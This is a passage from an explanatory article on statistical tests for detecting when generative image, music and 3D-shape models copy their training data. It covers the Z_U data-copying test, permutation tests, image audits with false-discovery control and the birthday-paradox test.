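*A Good Algorithm Does Not Steal – It Imitates* (Yin, Reuben and colleagues, 2021) uses a related method. It treats each note as a point with a starting time and a pitch, shifts one excerpt in time and pitch until as many points as possible coincide with those of another, and calculates the share that match. Suppose a generated excerpt has pitches 60, 62, 64 and 60 on successive beats, and a training excerpt has 67, 69, 71 and 72. Raising the first excerpt by seven semitones makes three of the four notes coincide, for a score of 0.75.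 Playing one excerpt at half speed would lower the score, because shifting does not change the time between notes.

The "originality report" first measures how much human composers in a collection borrow from themselves and one another, then applies the same measurement to a model's output. Music Transformer, a neural network, was less original than this human baseline when tested. Later in training, it reproduced excerpts from the pieces it had learned from.

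Developers of audio models can check for copies by comparing the tokens that represent the sound. In *MusicLM*, Agostinelli and colleagues (2023) gave Google's model the opening of training recordings and checked whether it continued them with the original tokens. Fewer than 0.2% of the five-second continuations matched exactly, even after a ten-second opening. Exact matching is strict, because a single different token can rule out a copy that a listener would notice. An approximate comparison, based on how often each token occurred, found matches for about 1% of the examples.

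Embeddings allow looser comparisons. Evans, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Music Generation with Latent Diffusion*, searched for copying by a model from Stability AI. They used CLAP to find 5,566 repeated recordings in the training data, generated music from the matching prompts, and listened to the outputs that CLAP placed closest to the training set. They heard no copies, but this method only finds copies that CLAP ranks near the top. An embedding that responds to genre and instruments might rank an unrelated track with the same sound above a copied melody in a new arrangement.

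A suitable cutoff is hard to find because composers share so much material. Many blues songs use the same twelve-bar chord sequence, and dance tracks often have the same tempo and drum pattern and similar synthesiser sounds. Short melodic patterns also recur by chance. If each step of a melody were one of five common intervals, there would be only 125 possible patterns of four notes, but almost 49 million of twelve notes. A long match is therefore much better evidence of copying than a short one, though even a long match can come from a scale or a standard accompaniment. A cutoff loose enough to catch an altered copy of a melody will also flag many pieces that only share its style.

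## How can one show that a model copies more than chance allows?

Real images resemble one another, so even a perfect model would sometimes produce something close to a training image. To interpret a similarity score or copy rate, the evaluator therefore needs a null distribution, which gives the values either measure would take if the model did not copy.

Nishankar and colleagues score the fidelity, memorisation and coverage of generated brain scans separately, each with features from a different layer of a network trained on radiology images. Their memorisation rate is the share of generated scans whose distance to the nearest real scan is below the median distance between a real scan and its nearest real neighbour. About half of any new real scans should also fall below that cutoff. Replacing half of the outputs with near-copies raised the rate from 1% to 51%, but real scans from other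 patients scored 47.8%, so a high rate alone does not show copying.

A rate near 50% could therefore come from a perfect model or from one that copies half the time. The model's original rate of 1% is no sign of copying, but it is well below the value for real data, which suggests that the generated scans are too far from real ones.

### The data-copying test

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, use held-out data as a baseline. They measure the distance from each generated image and each held-out image to its nearest training image, usually in an embedding. If the model were perfect, a randomly chosen generated image would be further from the training set than a randomly chosen held-out image half the time. If the model copies, this happens less than half the time.

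Comparing average distances would be simpler, but a few outliers can dominate an average. UCSD ML's *how to detect data copying in generative models* (2020), an explanation of the test for a wider audience, gives this as the reason for using ranks instead. The evaluator sorts all the distances from smallest to largest and adds up the ranks of the m generated images. If this sum is R and there are n held-out images, then

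U = R − m(m + 1)/2

is the number of pairs, out of mn, in which the generated image is further from the training set than the held-out one. The final score subtracts the value expected for a perfect model and divides by the standard deviation:

Z_U = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).

Suppose four held-out images are at distances 5, 6, 8 and 9 from the training set, and four generated images are at 1, 2, 3 and 7. The generated images have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 6, so R is 12 and U is 2. The generated image is further away in only 2 of the 16 pairs, and Z_U = (2 − 8)/√12 = −1.7.

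With more than about 20 images in each group, Z_U should roughly follow the standard normal distribution if the model is perfect. Meehan and colleagues interpret a value far below zero as copying and one far above zero as underfitting, meaning that the samples are too far from the data. For the same proportion of pairs, the score moves further from zero as the number of images grows. If the generated image were again further away in one pair out of eight, but with 500 images in each group, Z_U would be −20.5. Scores are therefore comparable only between tests of the same size.

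The first trial of the method used a simple density estimator that places a Gaussian around each training point. The narrower the Gaussians, the closer the estimator comes to reproducing the training points. On two-dimensional data, the score was close to zero at the width with the best likelihood and fell sharply for narrower Gaussians, while the Fréchet distance, precision and recall hardly changed.

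### Copying in one region

A model can copy in one region and underfit in another, and the two effects can cancel in an overall score. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the data into cells with k-means, calculate Z_U in each cell, and average the scores, weighting cells with more held-out images more heavily. In one variational autoencoder trained on MNIST, a cell with a score of −8.54 contained blurry replicas of training digits, while the samples in a cell with a score of +3.30 resembled no training digit.

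The cells must be large enough to contain a reasonable number of test images. For BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, having only 50 test images per class allowed just three cells. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) adds that a model could copy in regions whose shape k-means would never find. It proposes a different method guaranteed to detect copying given enough data.

BigGAN's scores stayed well below zero unless the researchers almost switched off truncation, a sampling method that reduces variety to improve fidelity. UCSD ML suggests that truncation may instead trade off between "copying and not copying", but a later result casts doubt on this reading.

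### Authenticity of single outputs

Z_U describes a whole model or region, so it cannot say which outputs to discard. Alaa and colleagues define a score, authenticity, that starts from single outputs. They treat the model distribution q as a mixture,

q = A q′ + (1 − A) c,

where c produces training examples with a little added noise and q′ produces everything else. Authenticity, A, is the share of outputs that are not noisy copies. If a test classifies one output in ten as a copy, the estimated authenticity is 0.9.

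It is hard to tell whether an output came from c or q′, since a model that has learned the data well will also produce some images near training examples. The answer depends on how much noise an output can contain and still count as a copy. Stein and colleagues found in 2023 that the memorisation metrics then in use did not distinguish copying from other faults.

### A negative score without any copying

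*The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, October 2026) shows that a model can get a strongly negative Z_U without using the training set. It starts with 200 training points and 200 held-out points drawn from a 10-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. Three models draw 500 samples from a Gaussian with the same centre, without using the training points. A fourth model copies a fifth of its samples from the training points.

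| Model | Average distance to the training set (2.14 for held-out points) | Z_U | p-value of the permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.7, no copying | 1.77 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Standard deviation 1.0, no copying | 2.18 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| Standard deviation 1.3, no copying | 2.69 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Standard deviation 1.0, 20% copies | 1.80 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Z_U makes the tight Gaussian in the first row look as if it copies far more than the model that actually copies.

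This happens because points near the centre are closer to other points on average. Two real points are typically √20 ≈ 4.5 apart, while a real point and a sample from the tight Gaussian are about √14.9 ≈ 3.9 apart. The samples are therefore unusually close to the training points, but they are just as close to the held-out points. Z_U can't detect this because it doesn't include the distance from the samples to the held-out points.

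Z_U is still a valid test of whether generated and held-out points are equally likely to be nearer to the training set, but rejecting that hypothesis does not show that the model copied. Truncation also concentrates a model's samples near the centre of its distribution, so BigGAN's negative scores could have the same cause as those of the tight Gaussian.

### Swapping the labels

Majhi and Bagchi replace the bell curve with a permutation test. The evaluator takes equal numbers of training and held-out images and computes any score of how much more the samples resemble the training images. A program then mixes the two sets of real images, randomly relabels half of them as "training" and the rest as "held-out", and computes the score again. After B such relabellings,

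p = (1 + number of relabellings with a score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + B).

This test is exact, meaning that a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis is that the real images are exchangeable given the model's samples, so every way of assigning the labels is equally likely. The score of the true labelling is then no more likely than that of a random relabelling to rank near the top, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any score and any number of images. With 199 relabellings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

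Swapping the training and held-out labels changes little for the tight Gaussian, because its samples are as close to one set of real points as to the other. The swap changes more for a model that copies, because some of its samples lie on particular training images and none lie on held-out ones.

The labels are certain to be exchangeable only if the held-out images are a random split from the same pool as the training images. If the training photographs came from one website and the held-out ones from another, a model could match the first set more closely in style without copying any photograph in it. Majhi and Bagchi therefore tested most of their CIFAR-10 models twice, once with the standard test images as the held-out set and once with images from the CIFAR-10 training set that the model had never seen, which are a true random split.

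### Copying or overfitting?

The permutation test is valid with any score, but what a rejection means depends on the score. An obvious choice is the share of samples whose nearest real image is a training image. For one GAN trained on only 50 images, this share was 83.6% and the test rejected the null hypothesis (p = 0.011), yet none of the GAN's 500 samples was a copy. The model had overfitted, so its samples tended to be closer to training images than to other real images.

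To detect copying alone, Majhi and Bagchi count only near-duplicates, which they define as samples whose pixel distance from a training image is less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images. The simplest score is the number of samples this close to a training image minus the number this close to a held-out image. A general tendency for samples to be closer to the training set does not affect this score, because only reproduction puts samples so close to particular images.

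The more elaborate score they recommend places a ball of radius r around every sample and every training image. When the copies are close and the training images are well separated, the overlaps between sample balls and training balls form one piece for each copied training image, however many times the model copied it. The method counts these pieces at every radius up to the near-duplicate limit, adds up the counts, and subtracts the same total computed for the held-out images. For speed, it first reduces the images to five dimensions.

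The table gives the results for diffusion models trained on different numbers of CIFAR-10 images. The p-values are for this overlap score, with the standard test images as held-out data.

| Training images | Copies among 500 samples | Different images copied | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 | 0.005 |
| 200 (second run) | 394 | 130 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 | 0.005 |
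| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 (second run) | 6 | 6 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 (three times as many steps) | 24 | 21 | 0.055 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

Copying almost disappears as the training set grows from 500 to 1,000 images, and longer training brings some of it back, as Bonnaire and colleagues would predict. The search found no copies for the largest training sets, but it covered at most 2,000 training images, so the model trained on 50,000 could have copied some of the other 48,000.

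Two models were trained separately on the same 200 images, and 109 of those images were copied by both. If the two sets of copied images were unrelated, we would expect them to have about 83 images in common, so some images seem to be easier to memorise than others.

Majhi and Bagchi tested 29 generators, of which 16 were diffusion models and 13 were variational autoencoders or GANs. Four models copied at least a fifth of their samples, and 24 copied nothing or almost nothing. They set aside the remaining model, which produced 24 copies, as a borderline case. The next table gives results from a random split wherever unused training images were available.

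| Score | Reference | Copying models detected, out of 4 | Other models flagged, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z_U | Bell curve | 4 | 10 |
| Share of samples nearest to a training image | Permutation test | 4 | 7 |
| Z_U | Permutation test | 4 | 5 |
| Overlap score | Permutation test | 4 | 1 |
| Count of near-duplicates | Permutation test | 4 | 0 |

The bell curve often fitted Z_U badly. After random relabelling, Z_U should average about zero, but its average ranged from about −11 for diffusion models trained on 200 images to more than +14 for one GAN. In pixel space, the diffusion models' samples were closer to all real images than real images were to one another, and the GAN's samples were further away.

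A test at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm in 24, so the overlap score's single false alarm is no mark against it. But the plain count did just as well, and Majhi and Bagchi say that restricting the test to near-duplicates is what separates copying from overfitting. The main advantages of the overlap score are that it depends less on the exact cutoff and reflects how many different images a model has copied.

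The 24 "other" models include the two with 2 and 6 copies, so a test scores better in the table if it misses small amounts of copying. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced some of a non-copying model's 500 samples with near-copies. The near-duplicate count and the overlap score detected the change in all five repetitions with 10 copies, but each missed it in some repetitions with 5. The share of samples nearest to a training image was reliable only from 50 copies. A test on 500 samples can therefore miss a model that copies 1% of the time.

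### Z_U for 3D shapes

In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied Z_U to models that generate objects such as chairs and cars. They measured the distance between two objects by comparing their outlines from ten viewpoints, because this method was best at finding the training shape that a generated shape had copied.

On chairs, the scores ranged from −7.02 for a model that produced replicas to +9.25 for one whose chairs were clearly new. Pu and colleagues also compared models with their entire training sets, found scores between −2.19 and +1.07, and concluded that recent large models copy little. One model scored −4.93 on chairs but +0.46 on its whole training set, as one would expect if copying in one category does not show up in the overall score.

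The result can also depend on the distance measure. For one model, Z_U was −5.60 with outlines, +2.49 with SSCD, the copy-detection embedding, and +15.70 with DINOv2. The model would therefore seem to copy when judged by outlines but to underfit when judged by either embedding.

A positive score can also mean that the shapes are too poor to resemble anything in the training set. Pu and colleagues therefore compare Z_U only between models with similar quality on test data. But they still interpret the score relative to zero, so Majhi and Bagchi's objection applies to it.

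### Auditing single images

A developer or rights holder may want to know which images a model has memorised. Majhi and Bagchi examined this with MemBench, a collection of prompts that cause Stable Diffusion 1.4 to reproduce training images. Sixty-one of the original images were still online, and 1,826 of the prompts lead to them. They scored each image by the median SSCD similarity between it and the outputs from its prompts.

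There are no labels to swap for a single image, so the reference values come from matched controls. These were 300 training images of a similar kind that the model had not memorised. The researchers generated 12 outputs from the caption of each control and scored them in the same way. The p-value of a candidate image is then

p = (1 + number of controls with a score at least as high) / 301.

Counting every image with a p-value below 0.05 as memorised would produce too many errors. If an auditor tested 1,000 images and the model had memorised 20 of them, about 49 of the other 980 would fall below 0.05 by chance, so most of the list would be wrong. The audit instead controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of wrong entries in the list. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the auditor sorts the 61 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value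 is at most 0.05 × k/61, and counts the first k images as memorised.

This procedure certified 36 of the 61 images. On average, at most 5% of the images on such a list should be wrongly certified, or about two in 36, but the guarantee does not apply to any particular image. To check the error rate, the researchers repeatedly treated 61 controls as candidates and used the other 239 as the reference. The audit wrongly certified at least one control in 0.01% of 20,000 random splits.

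The weakest certified image had a median similarity of 0.20, far below the usual cutoff of 0.5 for a copy. But the controls typically scored about 0.05 to 0.06, so 0.20 was unusual for this model. The model may still copy some of the other 25 images, because the median measures what a prompt usually produces and misses an image that the model reproduces only occasionally. When the researchers used the highest similarity instead of the median, for both candidates and controls, they certified about 46 images.

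### Two faulty reference distributions

Two simpler ways of choosing the reference values gave wrong answers. One compared a prompt's outputs with the original image and with random other images, and counted the original as memorised if it was the most similar. A caption describes its image, so a picture generated from "a red barn in snow" will resemble the original photograph more than it resembles a random one, even if the model hasn't memorised the original. Among 2,365 control images, this method falsely identified 596 as memorised.

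The other faulty method drew about 21 similarity values at random from a pool containing one output for each of many control captions, then took their median. Mixing the captions averages out the differences between them. Medians from the mixed pool had a standard deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.050 when all the outputs came from the same caption, as they do for a candidate image. The reference distribution was therefore only a third as wide as it should have been, and 47 images passed instead of 36.

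With only two outputs for each candidate and each control, the audit certified 37 images on average. Adding control captions helps more than adding outputs per caption, because the number of controls limits how small a p-value can be.

### Do measures against copying work?

MemBench also compares ways of preventing a model from copying. It counts an image as memorised if any output has a similarity to it above 0.5. Majhi and Bagchi applied this rule and their audit to the same outputs, generating new controls for each prevention method.

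| Method of prevention | Images certified by the audit | Images flagged by the rule | Outputs above 0.5, out of 1,811 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 | 447 |
| Random words added to the prompt | 11 | 22 | 171 |
| Random numbers added to the prompt | 10 | 22 | 181 |
| Less attention to the trigger words | 6 | 17 | 114 |
| Optimised prompt, standard setting | 0 | 21 | 73 |
| Optimised prompt, stronger setting | 0 | 9 | 21 |

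Measured by the rule, most of the methods roughly halve the number of memorised images. The audit shows much larger reductions, of between two-thirds and 100%. An image could drop off the certified list without having changed much, so the similarities were also checked directly. They fell for all 36 images under every method but barely changed for the controls.

The better reference distribution is probably not the main reason the verdicts differ, because the last column uses no reference distribution and also falls by 60% to 95%. The rule flags an image even if only one output in twenty is a copy, whereas the audit measures typical outputs. With the standard setting of the optimised prompt, the audit detects no copied images, but the model still reproduces 21 occasionally. Someone worried about a single leaked photograph would care more about those 21 images than about the audit's count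 of zero.

An audit can also miss copying if it tests for the wrong kind. For Stable Diffusion 2, Majhi and Bagchi matched prompts to 164 training images by their captions and certified none of the images as copied. Yet 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs had a similarity above 0.5 to some image on the list. Many of the images showed the same room with different flooring, a case of the template copying that Webster had described. When Majhi and Bagchi grouped the images into 56 families and tested whether the model copied each family, they detected copying in 27. The controls were generic captions that had little to do with flooring, so the false-discovery rate for this figure is not guaranteed.

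### Raising an alarm during generation

A detector that works while an image is forming could stop a copy before the model finishes it. But each step it checks adds another chance of a false alarm. If that chance were 5% at each of 18 steps, and the steps were independent, the detector would wrongly stop 60% of new images.

*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of keeping the false-alarm rate for the whole process at 5%, using a CIFAR-10 diffusion model that works without prompts. At each step, a small network estimates the chance that the image will end up as a copy. It bases this estimate on either how sharply the model's output responds to changes in its input or how unevenly the model's internal channels respond.

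The Bonferroni method divides the 5% among the steps, leaving 0.28% for each. This is safe but too cautious, because the scores at neighbouring steps are similar, so an image that causes a false alarm at one step often causes one at the next. The method also needs at least 359 examples of images that are not copies, since a chance of 0.28% cannot be estimated from fewer.

The alternative is to record only each new image's highest score across all steps. The threshold is the value that about 95% of these maxima stay below. A future image that is exchangeable with those used to set the threshold has at most a 5% chance of ever crossing it. This method needs only 19 examples.

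| Signal | Method | False alarms | Copies detected | Average noise level at detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of response | Bonferroni | 2.1% | 99.4% | 5.3 |
| Sharpness of response | Highest score | 4.4% | 99.8% | 5.4 |
| Unevenness of channels | Bonferroni | 1.7% | 99.4% | 4.9 |
| Unevenness of channels | Highest score | 5.0% | 99.6% | 7.7 |

Generation starts at a noise level of 80, so a higher number in the last column means earlier detection. Using the highest score led to clearly earlier detection with only one of the two signals.

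The detection rates are for an easy version of the problem. Jing and colleagues counted an output as a copy if its SSCD similarity to a training image was above 0.9 and as new if it was below 0.5, and excluded the rest. They tested only one small model. The detector does not search the training set while it runs, but training it and setting its threshold requires first comparing many finished images with that set.

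### What can one learn without the training data?

All these tests need the training images, at least during setup. An outsider who has found some of those images can audit them, as Majhi and Bagchi did with Stable Diffusion, but the result is a lower bound on what the model has memorised. Even if the audit finds no copies, the model may still copy training images that the outsider did not find.

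An outsider also rarely has a random split. When Majhi and Bagchi tested Stable Diffusion as a whole, they had to assume that the memorised images and the controls were exchangeable, and one of their scores contradicted this. Someone who plans ahead can avoid the problem by making two marked versions of an image and publishing one at random. If a developer later trains on the published version, the unpublished one is a proper control. But tests of this kind show only that the developer used the image, not that the model reproduces it.

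With only a model's output, one can still look for repeats. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, based a test on the birthday paradox, the fact that among 23 people two are more likely than not to share a birthday. If a model produces N images with equal probability, the chance of at least one repeat among s samples is about

1 − exp(−s²/2N).

This reaches one half when s = √(2N ln 2), or about 1.18√N. For the imaginary model limited to a million pictures, that is about 1,180 samples.

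Generated images are rarely identical in every pixel, so Arora and Zhang used a program to pick the 20 most similar pairs in each batch and then checked those pairs for duplicates by eye. With two GANs trained on CelebA, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. They estimated from this that each GAN could produce at most about 400², or 160,000, different faces, fewer than the 200,000 or so in its training set. (The exact formula gives about 115,000.) With a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, batches of only 50 images contained duplicates that often for cars and frogs.

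The estimate assumes that the images are about equally likely. If a model produced one picture 10% of the time and never repeated any other, 20 samples would contain a repeat about 61% of the time, even though the model's output was otherwise enormously varied. Producing one picture so often is a serious fault, but it is different from the lack of variety that the estimate would suggest.

Repeated images in a model's output do not show that it copies its training data. A lookup table of 50,000 training photographs would have a 50% chance of producing a repeat within about 263 samples, and so would a model that could generate only 50,000 pictures, none of them in the training set. To rule out memorisation, Arora and Zhang had to search the training set for the images their GANs repeated. They found nothing similar and concluded that the GANs lacked variety but had not memorised the set.
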